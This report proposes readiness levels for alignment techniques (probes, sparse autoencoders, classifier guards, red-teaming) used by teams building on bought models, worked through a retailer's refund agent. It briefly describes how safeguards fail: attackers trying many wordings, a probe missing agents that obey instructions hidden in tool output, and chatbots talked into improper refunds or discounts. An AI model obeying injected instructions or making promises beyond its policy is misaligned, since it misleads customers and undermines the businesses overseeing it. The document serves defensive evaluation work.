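# Readiness levels for alignment techniques outside frontier laboratories

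## The techniques and the teams that might use them

An alignment technique is a method for keeping an AI system's behaviour within what its developers and users intend, or for detecting when it strays. Probes and sparse autoencoders work on the numbers a model computes internally. Classifier guards check the text going into and out of the model, and red-teaming is a search for inputs that make the system fail. Much of the research on these methods comes from frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models. Whether anyone else can rely on the methods depends on how mature they are. Aerospace engineers grade the maturity of a technology with readiness levels.

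Suppose a retailer's engineers are building a customer-support agent, which is a language model that answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds. They pay a supplier for the model rather than training it themselves. Such agents are already on sale, and PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) describes new ones from Amazon's cloud business. The retailer's lawyers require in writing that the agent never promise a customer a refund that the returns policy does not allow. Before launch, somebody has to sign a document explaining how the system meets this requirement, and the engineers want to know whether they can include any alignment technique in it.

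The lawyers have reasons to want these techniques. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved customer, Jake Moffatt, to apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, although the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026) reports a similar German judgment of 12 May 2026 against a cosmetic-surgery clinic whose chatbot gave its doctors specialist titles they did not hold. That judgment was not yet final when he wrote. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the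 two cases as early signs that judges will hold companies to a chatbot's statements as they would to any other text on a website. Customers may also give companies a reason to use these techniques. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes someone who spent an hour talking a small British firm's chatbot into an 80% discount, though the evidence is thin because the story comes from a social-media post.

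Ordinary code covers part of the requirement. The service that pays refunds can check each order against the policy and decline anything outside it, even if the model requests it. Many teams build this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and describes agents that could only read data, agents in sealed test environments and agents that needed human approval at critical steps. But a payment check doesn't cover what the model tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund that did not exist, without moving any money. To check the model's statements, the engineers need something that can judge text.

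### What an outside team lacks

The retailer's engineers are an outside team, meaning that they build on a model they did not train. Most obviously, they lack access to the model's internals. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into grades. Black-box access allows a person to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and white-box access opens everything, including activations and the ability to retrain. The paper defines these grades with safety evaluators in mind, but they apply equally to customers. A team that reaches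 a model through a supplier's interface usually has black-box access. A team that downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, has white-box access as long as it runs the model itself.

Most teams seem to choose closed models. Pan and colleagues studied 20 cases, and the team used a closed model in 17 of them. The other three teams had a particular reason not to, such as the cost of very high volumes or rules against sharing data. Fourteen of the 20 teams used their models without further training. These counts are a rough guide, because the interviews date from 2025 and began in the researchers' own professional network, at large technology companies with AI research groups. A typical retailer is probably less well equipped than the teams in the sample.

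A team without access to a closed model's internals can run a small open-weight model, called a sidecar, next to it, feed both the same text and read the sidecar's activations instead. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes such a system, which the interpretability company built with the Japanese online retailer Rakuten to find personal details in customers' messages. The sidecar was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion parameters. A sidecar's activations reflect how the sidecar processes the text, so they give no direct evidence of what the main model is computing. This hardly matters for a question like "does this reply promise money?", because the answer is in the text, but it would matter a great deal for a question about the main model's hidden aims.

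Data is even scarcer. Before launch, the retailer has no record of how customers will try to manipulate its agent, whereas a frontier laboratory can study attacks across enormous traffic. In three-quarters of the cases that Pan and colleagues studied, teams had no curated set of tasks with expected answers and relied on user feedback, live comparisons of versions and monitoring. Privacy may also prevent teams from using the records that do exist. In Pan and colleagues' wider survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Goodfire trained its probes entirely on invented messages because the real ones contained real people's details, and it had no access to Rakuten's production data during training.

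Staff and budget also limit which techniques a team can use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches. Few retailers would approve that share for a support desk. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* quotes the technology chief of the password company 1Password, who advises firms without AI security experts to combine platform defaults, automation and some targeted expertise. This is sensible advice, but it makes the maturity of those defaults more important.

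### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and outputs a score for some property of the text. The simplest kind is linear. Write x₁, x₂, … xₙ for the activations of a text's n tokens at one chosen layer, each a list of d numbers, and w for a list of d weights. As Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, define it, the score is the weighted sum for each token, averaged over all tokens:

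score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

The probe flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. For example, a toy model might have two numbers per token, with probe weights of 1 and 0.5, and produce a three-token reply with activations (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, −1). The weighted sums are 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is their average, 1.5, and a threshold of 1 produces a flag. If the reply had seven more harmless tokens that each scored zero, the average would fall to 0.45 and the probe would not flag it, although the offending words would still be there. This dilution is one reason the Gemini team tried other ways of combining tokens.

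To find the weights, a team collects texts with and without the property, labels them, runs them through the model and saves the activations. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, then adjusts the weights to separate the two groups' scores as well as possible. Running the probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations when it processes the text, whereas a sidecar requires computation of its own.

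Some of this work has already been done. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team AI Security Lab, comes with probes for 29 open-weight models and code to run them inside two common serving systems, with a reported overhead below 0.5%. The probes score the intent of a request, the safety of a response and the risk that the response contains invented facts. The intent categories include sexual content, crime and cybersecurity, but none covers refund policy, so the retailer would still need labelled examples for its own requirement.

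### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to interpret because each may help represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network. Its encoder turns a token's activations into a much longer list of features, and its decoder approximately rebuilds the activations from that list. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the number or size of the features in use, so only a few features are active for any token. Goodfire's SAE turned the sidecar's 4,096 numbers per token into 32,768 features. One of the SAEs tested in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) has about 131,000 features, of which 114 are active on average.

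Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as mentions of living rooms. The features start without labels, so people or other language models look at the texts that activate each one and write a description.

An SAE needs a probe on top of it to flag anything. This SAE probe takes the SAE's features as input instead of raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues built theirs by running labelled examples through the encoder and comparing each feature's average activity in the two labelled groups. They kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most and fitted a logistic regression to those. Goodfire instead used a random forest to classify each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

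The probe appeals to outside teams because they can inspect what it relies on. If a detector of refund promises depends on a feature for the word "sorry", an engineer can see the problem before a customer does. However, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn that a feature can predict a property well without the model itself using that feature. Such a feature may be acceptable for a text filter, but it is not enough to explain why the agent made a bad promise.

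### Classifier guards

A classifier guard is a separate model that labels text as allowed or not allowed. It can check the customer's message before the main model runs, so the software can refuse if the guard finds, for example, an attempt at manipulation. It can also check the main model's draft reply before the software decides whether to send it. The retailer's requirement concerns what the agent promises, so checking replies matters most, although checking messages might catch a customer who spends an hour bargaining. A guard works with a closed model because it needs only text.

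Guards come in two designs. A conventional guard learns the rule from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the written policy, so a change of policy requires new labels and new training. A policy-reading guard takes the policy as an input, along with the text to judge, and reasons from it to a verdict. OpenAI released open-weight models of this type in October 2025. This design appeals to the retailer because its returns policy already exists and its lawyers can edit it. OpenAI says that the models can be slow and expensive to run, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. To limit the delay and expense, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the texts that need the slower check. A policy-reading guard can use only the information the team gives it, so it has no basis for applying a 30-day limit on returns without the order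 date.

Every guard is one more model to run. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) lists the drawbacks as added delay, memory use and deployment work. Delay is awkward in a chat window, where customers expect words to appear as the model produces them. If a guard waits for the complete reply, the team must either hold back the whole reply or show text that it may have to retract.

### Red-teaming

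Red-teaming starts from a forbidden outcome, in this case a promise of an improper refund. Testers need only black-box access to the system. They write or generate messages that might produce the outcome, send them, judge the replies and record which ones worked. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the testers are usually subject experts, paid crowdworkers or automated methods, including other language models.

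Red-teaming produces a list of failures, and an agent becomes safer only if somebody fixes them. Security people give that work to a "blue team", which a team outside a frontier laboratory may not have. The testing is also harder than it looks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most employees who do it have little grounding in legal, linguistic or cultural questions, and that many exercises attack only the model, though the weakness may lie in the surrounding system. For the retailer, that system includes the order database and the refund service.

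### What each technique contributes

| Technique | What the team needs | What it produces | Prevents, detects or measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, from an open-weight main model or a sidecar; labelled examples | A score for each token or text | Detects; prevents only if software acts on the score |
| SAE with a probe | The same, plus an SAE for that exact model and layer | A score, and a list of the features behind it | Detects; prevents only if software acts on the score |
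| Classifier guard | Text only; labelled examples or a written policy; computing power for another model | A label, sometimes with reasons | Detects; prevents if the software blocks on the label |
| Red-teaming | Access to the complete system; testers or attack software; a way to judge results | A list of inputs that succeeded | Only measures |

The table omits the familiar method of training models to refuse harmful requests, because suppliers do this training and outside teams only buy the resulting model. The training prevents some failures, but Kramár and colleagues judge it currently too weak to be a sufficient defence against misuse, and *GLiGuard* (2026) gives the same weakness as the reason for adding guards. A supplier's safety results also apply to only one version of a model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026)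 includes a template notice that these results do not automatically carry over to fine-tuned descendants.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a probe on the same model they built it for, which leaves open what happens after a routine update. A sidecar has an unexpected advantage here because the retailer decides when to change it, and a supplier's update to the main model doesn't affect the sidecar's activations for a given text.

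### Counting the errors

Suppose the engineers read 100 of the agent's replies and find that ten promise an improper refund and 90 are fine. The base rate, the share of real violations, is 10%. The engineers then run a guard over the same replies, and it flags eight of the ten violations and nine of the acceptable replies, for a total of 17.

The guard's recall, the share of violations it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80%, so its miss rate is 20%. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable replies it wrongly flags, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. Someone reviewing the 17 flagged replies would find eight real violations, so the guard's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 47%. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision also depends on how common violations are, and it drops sharply when they are rarer than one in ten.

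If the engineers raise the guard's threshold, it might flag only six violations and three acceptable replies. The false-positive rate would fall to about 3% and precision would rise to 67%, but four in ten bad promises would now reach customers. The retailer has to decide which setting is better by comparing the harm from a wrongly blocked reply with the harm from a bad promise.

These figures describe only the 100 replies that produced them. If the engineers got those replies by posing as customers, in tidy English, the guard may do worse in December with people who paste in whole email threads or switch languages halfway through. Such a difference between the data used to build or test a method and the data it handles in use is called a distribution shift. Goodfire's probes faced a large one, from invented messages to real ones that varied more in length and format. The "never" in the retailer's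 requirement amounts to a demand for 100% recall on all future traffic, which the engineers cannot honestly promise after testing on only ten violations. They would do better to go back to the lawyers and agree on a miss rate that a test could check, for named languages and kinds of customer.

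## Readiness scales from NASA to machine learning

A miss rate measured on replies that the engineers wrote themselves means less than one measured on real customers' conversations. Space engineers have a similar problem with hardware, since a part that works on a bench may fail in orbit. They rate a technology's maturity with a technology readiness level (TRL), from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for proven use. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first version, with seven levels, in 1974, and the agency adopted nine levels in the 1990s. The US Department of Defense has used the scale in procurement since the early 2000s, and the European Commission adopted it for Horizon 2020, the research funding programme that began in 2014. GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, an appendix from the US Congress's audit office, describes TRLs as the most common measure of technology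 readiness.

### NASA's nine levels

The table below paraphrases NASA's wording, as reproduced in *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (National Academies Press). *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) groups the levels into three bands by where testing takes place.

| Level | What the developers have done | Band |
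|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles | Laboratory |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application | Laboratory |
| 3 | Proved the critical function by analysis and experiment | Laboratory |
| 4 | Made the basic components work together on a bench | Laboratory |
| 5 | Tested the components in a relevant environment | Relevant environment |
| 6 | Demonstrated a model or prototype of the system in a relevant environment | Relevant environment |
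| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the operational environment | Operation |
| 8 | Completed the final system and qualified it through tests | Operation |
| 9 | Used the final system successfully on real missions | Operation |

A relevant environment simulates the conditions of real use or comes close to them. A 1995 description by NASA's John Mankins, reproduced in an appendix from National Academies Press, clarifies how this differs from the laboratory. At level 4, engineers might test a control algorithm for aircraft electronics partly on a computer and partly on bench hardware, such as a gyroscope, with simulated inputs from the vehicle. At level 5, the test has to be much more faithful to real use, and the components have to work with reasonably realistic versions of whatever surrounds them. At level 7, engineers test the prototype in the real environment instead of a simulated one.

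For the retailer, sorting replies that its own engineers wrote would be laboratory work. Running the guard in a full copy of the support system, on old chats between customers and human staff, would come closer to a relevant environment. Operation begins when the guard reads live conversations. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues note that even at level 9, general use can expose flaws that force the owner to withdraw a system and reconsider its level.

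### The objection from predictable hardware

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025), a paper on US military systems, objects that the scale's designers had mainly hardware in mind. Mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, so a few well-chosen tests reveal a lot. A learned model may pass a demonstration in real conditions, which is enough for level 7, and then fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a program that recognises targets in clear weather may fail in fog.

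This is a good objection to relying on a single demonstration, but a weaker one to ranking evidence by environment, because distribution shift is itself a reason to give more weight to tests near real use. The inference that something that worked in an environment will keep working there is usually safe for a valve but often unsafe for a classifier. Readiness levels adapted for AI therefore have to specify the range of inputs a rating covers, require enough data from that range, and include a rule for what happens when the inputs or the model change. Attackers make all of this harder because they look for inputs that the tests left out.

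Critics of the scale's use in European research policy object instead that its definitions became less concrete as it spread beyond space programmes. Anyone adapting the scale to AI needs to make those definitions concrete again.

### Narrow claims and general ones

AI Watch, the European Commission's monitoring service for AI, is mainly concerned with the range of inputs. Its first study of the subject, *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), introduced charts plotting readiness against generality, or how many kinds of task and setting a technology should handle. The study covered technologies including machine translation, facial recognition and self-driving cars, and the 2022 edition added more. Both editions found high readiness for narrow versions of a technology and much lower readiness for general ones.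 For example, a driverless train may be ready for an underground line but not for the general railway network.

On this view the retailer can't give its guard one rating. "Detects breaches of company policy" is a broader claim than "detects promises of improper refunds in English chats", and one may have much stronger evidence than the other even if the same model does both jobs. The charts work well for keeping a broad claim from being rated on evidence for a narrow one. But even a narrow guard can get worse when customers start writing differently, and the charts do little about such changes because AI Watch kept the standard definitions of the levels and illustrated them with examples instead of writing stricter requirements for AI.

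### Reviews, cards and planned returns

*Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2022) redefines the levels around data and software. The scale starts at 0, for theory without experiments. At levels 1 to 3, a team works with samples, simulated data or public benchmarks and brings its code up to prototype standard. Level 4 requires real, representative data from the intended use. From levels 5 to 7, the team turns the model into a module in a larger application and tests how it handles changes in the data before integrating it with existing systems. Level 8 includes a shadow run, in which the model processes live traffic but nobody acts on its output. Level 9 is deployment, with monitoring of the data and the model's performance.

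The machine-learning scale's level numbers don't match NASA's. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, match level 4 of the machine-learning scale to level 5 of the European version of NASA's scale. If a supplier advertises "level 4" without naming the scale, readers therefore can't tell whether anyone tested the product on real data.

A project moves up a level only after a review. At level 0 the head of the research team is the only reviewer. Applied AI specialists and engineers join at level 3, and by level 8 the panel represents everyone with a stake in the product and reviews each requirement and the evidence for it. A document called a TRL Card accompanies the technology from level to level and records its data sources, versions and assumptions.

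Lavin and colleagues expect projects to move down as well as up, and they call a return to an earlier level a switchback. Some switchbacks follow a discovery or a disappointing review, but any change to a component of a deployed system requires a switchback to level 7 or lower. If the retailer's supplier replaced the model behind a guard, the engineers would have to repeat the integration tests, however well the old version had performed.

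Returning to an earlier research level is hard for outside teams. Most machine-learning projects start at about level 4, with ready-made methods or models, and Lavin and colleagues warn that a team may be unequipped to return to levels it never went through. A retailer that finds a basic fault in a guard it bought can add examples, adjust the threshold or change suppliers, but it probably can't redesign the guard.

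Their scale also gives a system the level of its least ready part. This rule makes sense when every part has to work, as with a guard that needs the order date to apply a 30-day limit. It works less well for layered protections. If ordinary code already blocks every improper payout, adding an experimental guard doesn't make payouts any less safe, but the rule, read strictly, would still lower the system's level. Vasquez and colleagues apply the rule only to essential parts, which solves the problem as long as somebody decides honestly which parts are essential.

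This adaptation answers the hardware objection most fully, because it requires real data before level 5 and includes monitoring for drift after launch. Each team must still decide how low the error rate has to be. The level definitions also cover attackers only briefly, mainly by calling for teams to collect adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) at level 6, which is a different threat from a customer who bargains with a chatbot for an hour.

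### Minimum standards and caps

A system can work well in a field trial even if nobody has checked its training data or taught its operators when to distrust it. *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) therefore adds five dimensions with minimum standards for deployment. Alignment means that the system's behaviour matches the goals and limits its commanders set. Justified confidence means that test results support trust in the system. Governance covers oversight and accountability, human readiness covers the system's users, and data readiness covers its data.

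Vasquez and colleagues report that a commercially mature system, at TRL 9, can score as low as 1 under this framework. Browne and colleagues applied the framework to hypothetical systems, so the result illustrates how strict minimum standards can be, but buyers can't use it to estimate how many real products would fall short.

Some of the standards are also rather loose. Browne and Bailey would hold back a system that invented information in 10% of trials until its developers reduced the rate to an acceptable level, but they set no general figure for that level. They admit that "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement. They answer the hardware objection by demanding much wider testing, including red-teaming, but the buyer still has to decide what counts as a pass.

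Vasquez and colleagues combine the AI Watch levels, the machine-learning levels and an older scheme with six dimensions of AI and data readiness. The dimensions are the specification of the task, the existence of data, its quality, its legality, the availability of expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. A project first receives a level, e, for the most realistic environment in which its developers have tested it. Each dimension then receives a cap, c, of 9 if there is no demonstrated gap, or 6 or 4 if there is one, depending on how serious it is. A final cap, r, is 7 for a project in a regulated field without a stated certification and 9 otherwise. The result is the smallest of these numbers:

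level = min(e, c₁, c₂, … c₆, r)

Suppose that a company has piloted a guard with real users, so e is 7, but its lawyers have found that the legality of using customers' messages is unresolved. The cap for legality is 4, so the guard's level is 4 regardless of its benchmark scores.

Two of the scale's other rules are useful for outside teams. Plans don't count as evidence, so "we will test this on live traffic in the spring" adds nothing. A project also doesn't inherit the maturity of a ready-made component. Even if another company has used a guard for years, the retailer's use of it still starts from the evidence the retailer has.

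The treatment of missing information is more questionable. If a project's description doesn't mention a dimension, the cap stays at 9. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule because their program reads only written descriptions, and a single language model tended to invent gaps where a text just didn't mention something. But the rule favours people who leave things out. In their tests, a thesis on detecting tomatoes fell from level 5 to level 4 because its author admitted that the validation images were unbalanced between classes. It would have stayed at 5 if the author had not mentioned this. For a safety decision, it seems better to treat missing evidence as a gap, at least when the supplier could easily have provided it.

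### Whether raters agree

A scale is much less useful if two competent people give the same technology different levels. There is little evidence on how often this happens. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had an independent panel of specialists evaluate their ratings, and they acknowledge that levels are hard to estimate. A panel that comments on existing ratings can catch mistakes, but it doesn't test whether several people would choose the same level without seeing each other's answers.

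The clinical review *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* used a stricter procedure. Its two reviewers rated every study independently and chose the lower of two neighbouring levels when a report was too vague to decide between them. This makes the ratings cautious, though reviewers can still disagree about which reports are too vague.

The most direct figures come from a 2025 study by Betancourt and colleagues, described by Vasquez and colleagues, that compared a language-model assistant's ratings with those of experts. The assistant was trained on about 2,500 examples and tested on eight real prototypes. It matched the experts' level exactly on four prototypes (50%), was one level off on three (37.5%), and was further off on one. Eight prototypes is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't show how closely the experts would have agreed with each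 other. An error of one level can also matter a great deal, because moving from level 6 to level 7 means moving from simulation to real use.

Vasquez and colleagues' own experiment is more revealing about the wording of a scale. They gave one language model summaries of ten graduate theses in four set-ups. Three set-ups each used a single prompt containing one scale, either the original NASA scale, the AI Watch version or their merged scale. The fourth split the merged scale among several separately prompted copies of the model and used ordinary code to apply the caps.

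| Set-up | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's scale, one prompt | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| AI Watch version, one prompt | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Merged scale, one prompt | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Merged scale, divided among several prompts | 4.5 | 3–5 |

No thesis received the same level from all four set-ups, and the levels for three theses ranged from 4 to 7. With the AI Watch version, the model gave one thesis a 7 because its algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model's explanation included the caveat that one object was weak evidence, but the model did not lower the level.

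The experiment had no expert ratings for comparison, so it can't show which set-up was right, and the theses all came from one institution. It does show that changing the rubric can move the rating for the same evidence by a level or two, and that a reservation in the notes doesn't affect the rating unless a rule connects the two. Browne and Bailey would have an independent team assign the rating to counter developers' optimism. This is sensible, but the team would still have to guess if the rubric were vague.

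### The institution and the agent

A technology may be ready before the organisation that wants it is ready to use it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two systems in a large public education system that worked well technically and then stalled. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer some of them for help. The team collected data and built an early model within two months, but bringing in more schools took over six more months because each school needed approvals, coordination and access. The other system analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The reviewers wanted limits on who could see the risk scores, a formal route for referring children and a plan for changes of leadership before the system was used more widely.

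From these cases Legara and colleagues derive five dimensions of institutional readiness: fit with the institution's procedures, data arrangements, capacity for human oversight, funding beyond the pilot, and legal clarity. They deliberately give decisions such as "pilot only" instead of an overall score, because a shortage of trained staff might justify a small trial while unlawful data sharing should stop the project. Two cases can't establish that these are the right dimensions, but they show that a system with a high technical level may still not be put into use. Uren and Edwards make a related distinction in *Technology readiness and the organizational journey towards AI adoption*. They interviewed AI experts and used TRLs as a benchmark to describe how organisations adopt AI.

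A retailer could easily have this problem with a guard that flags replies reliably. If no employee has time to read the flags, customers will receive the same bad promises as before. That failure would be the retailer's, and it would be no reason to lower the guard's technical rating.

A capable agent may still not be ready for release. A support agent, for example, may handle returns well but lack an approved scope, a monitoring plan or a way to roll back a faulty version. In *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, Bousetouane (2026) scores agents out of 100 on behaviour, context (their instructions, tools and supporting information), compliance and governance. The overall score is the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the four scores' product. An agent with scores of 95, 90, 90 and 20 gets about 63, whereas an ordinary average would give it 74. Serious faults, such as breaking the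 rules on using tools, cap the overall score below the level needed for release. Missing evidence also blocks release, whereas Vasquez and colleagues treat silence in the opposite way.

Bousetouane works for the company that develops the tool used to calculate the score, and he tested whether the score predicts failures in that tool's own tests. The evidence for this formula is therefore limited, but his distinction between capability and readiness doesn't depend on the formula.

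### Ratings for alignment techniques

All of these frameworks rate AI technologies, systems or institutions. None appears to include published ratings for probes, guards or other alignment techniques, though some come fairly close. Lavin and colleagues allow a team to rate an individual model, algorithm or software module, so an engineer could apply their levels to a probe. At level 4 they suggest measuring precision and recall, but they set no minimum for either and say little about determined attackers. Guinard (2026), in *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)*, proposes nine levels for prompts, with thresholds that stop a strong score in one area from hiding a weak one in another. These levels could apply to a written instruction that forbids refund promises, but not to a classifier that checks whether the agent obeyed it.

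An appendix to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) paraphrases other specialised scales for algorithms, manufacturing, commercialisation, machine learning, human users and organisations' commitment to a technology. It also mentions one for data, but includes none for safeguards. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* describes how hard the alignment of powerful AI might turn out to be, and which techniques would be sufficient at each level. These levels don't measure readiness, since a technique that would be sufficient if alignment proves easy could still be years from working software.

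Browne and Bailey include alignment as one of their five criteria, but they treat it as a property of the system under assessment. Their method for checking it relies partly on red-teaming, in which a system fails if testers can provoke a forbidden action. The result depends on the testers' skill, so Browne and Bailey are assuming that red-teaming is mature, and an outside team would want that maturity rated.

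*AGI Safety*, part of an AI safety textbook, comes closest to rating the techniques themselves. It describes most of the alignment solutions it discusses as having "very low" TRLs, but only in passing. A footnote explains NASA's scale, but the text gives no technique a number and cites no assessment. The chapter is about solutions that would keep working as AI systems approach or exceed human abilities. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers already use this method in chatbots with very large numbers of users, so "very low" would be plainly wrong for the modest claim that it makes a chatbot more helpful and polite. The textbook's judgement is much easier to defend if the claim is that the method would remove deception from a highly capable system. A rating for an alignment technique therefore has to specify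 the exact claim being rated, including who might be trying to defeat the technique.

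## A readiness scale for alignment techniques

The nine levels below are this report's own adaptation of the earlier scales to alignment techniques. As with NASA's levels, a test counts for more the closer it comes to real use.

| Level | What somebody has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stated the principle |
| 2 | Obtained an exploratory result on toy data |
| 3 | Beaten simple baselines on public benchmarks |
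| 4 | Replicated the result independently on other models, with usable code |
| 5 | Shown that the technique holds on data resembling the intended use |
| 6 | Shown it inside a working application and measured its costs |
| 7 | Run it on live traffic, in a shadow run or a pilot |
| 8 | Met written limits on error, delay and cost while the technique enforces decisions |
| 9 | Kept it running, with monitoring and re-testing, in more than one outside organisation |

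Levels 1 to 3 follow Vasquez and colleagues, who treat a benchmark result with baseline comparisons as the first proof of principle. For a detector of self-harm messages, a simple baseline might be a list of keywords. A probe that can't beat the list is hardly worth maintaining. Lavin and colleagues are the source of the requirements for sound code, realistic data, integration into a larger application and monitoring after launch. They put the shadow run at level 8, but here it belongs to level 7 because a safeguard that only records its decisions hasn't yet blocked anyone.

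Two requirements have no close counterpart in the earlier scales. Level 4 requires independent replication because models represent things differently, so a probe that works on one may do badly on another. Level 9 requires more than one outside organisation because a single success may depend on one unusually good engineer. Nobody has tested whether two people using this scale would choose the same level for the same technique.

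### Rules for assigning a level

1. Evidence for a narrow claim raises only that claim.
2. The weakest essential part sets the level.
3. A claim to stop people who adapt to the safeguard stays at level 5 or below until somebody tests it against such people.
4. Operation inside a frontier laboratory counts as level 6 at most for an outside team.
5. A change of model or traffic returns the technique to level 5 until somebody re-tests it.

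The rule about narrow claims comes from AI Watch's charts of readiness against generality, but a claim about a safeguard needs more detail than those charts provide. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, lists eight things that determine what a claim about an activation probe means, including what the probe predicts, when it reads the activations, how the team set the threshold, and what counts as one alarm. The last is easy to overlook. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent. In a harmless conversation of 20 messages, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A company that planned to review 1% of harmless conversations would have about 18 times as many to read.

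The claim should also include error rates. Otherwise a probe that catches one violation in five could reach level 7 just by completing a shadow run. In one of Gao's tests, a probe had to predict whether an AI agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had hidden in a tool's output. The probe scored unsafe attempts above safe ones about 92% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.92). Yet at a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases and treats the result as under-supported. Even so, "ranks unsafe attempts above safe ones" and "catches most unsafe attempts with few false alarms" need separate ratings.

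The weakest-part rule has a precedent in NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to the agency's engineering handbook. It rates a system at the level of its least ready element, and lower still if the elements have never worked together. A probe's essential parts are the model it reads, the probe's own weights, its threshold and the code that acts on a flag. If somebody guessed the threshold, the probe's rating can't be higher than the threshold's. The rule doesn't cover a second safeguard that only adds another check; that safeguard gets its own rating.

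Safeguards against attackers need a separate rule because attackers choose their inputs. An attacker can try 50 wordings and keep the one that works, so a low average miss rate on other people's messages offers little protection. Tests on recorded attacks can support a claim up to level 5 because those attacks resemble the intended use, but the people who wrote them were usually attacking something else. Above level 5, the danger is that a safeguard completes a pilot without trouble only because nobody tried to defeat it.

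The cap on evidence from frontier laboratories applies even if a laboratory's guard has handled far more traffic than any retailer will ever see. Vasquez and colleagues' rule against inherited maturity applies here too, because the retailer's model, customers and staff are all different. NASA treats reused equipment in a similar way. A proven system that moves to a new architecture and environment drops to level 5 at first, and engineers may restore it to 6 or 7 if the new setting is close to the old one. The cap is also only a fairly small setback for an outside team, because a successful shadow run on its own traffic takes the guard to level 7.

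The last rule is stricter than Lavin and colleagues' version, which returns a changed system to their level 7 or lower. A probe depends on the model's internal numbers, so a new model can stop it working even if the rest of the application stays the same. Even level 5 is strictly too high, because nobody has yet shown that the probe works on the new model. The rule stops at 5 because the team already has the data, labels and code for a re-test. If the re-test fails, the claim drops to 4.

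### A probe for self-harm messages

Suppose a company runs an English-language study app for teenagers, with a chat tutor built on an open-weight model. It wants a probe to flag messages in which a student talks about self-harm, so that a counsellor can respond. The claim is that the probe catches at least 80% of such messages in English and flags no more than 1% of harmless ones. A university group has published the method, and two other groups have obtained similar results on other models and released their code, which puts the claim at level 4.

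The engineers fit the probe to their own model and run it for four weeks without acting on its flags. The app receives about 14,000 messages a day, so a 1% false-positive rate means roughly 140 false flags a day. Counsellors label the flagged messages and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the probe missed. The probe performs as claimed, and the engineers record how much delay and computation it adds. The claim moves to level 7, because testing on real messages inside the working app also provides the evidence needed for levels 5 and 6.

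When the company then replaces the tutor's model with the developer's next release without changing the probe or its threshold, the claim returns to level 5.

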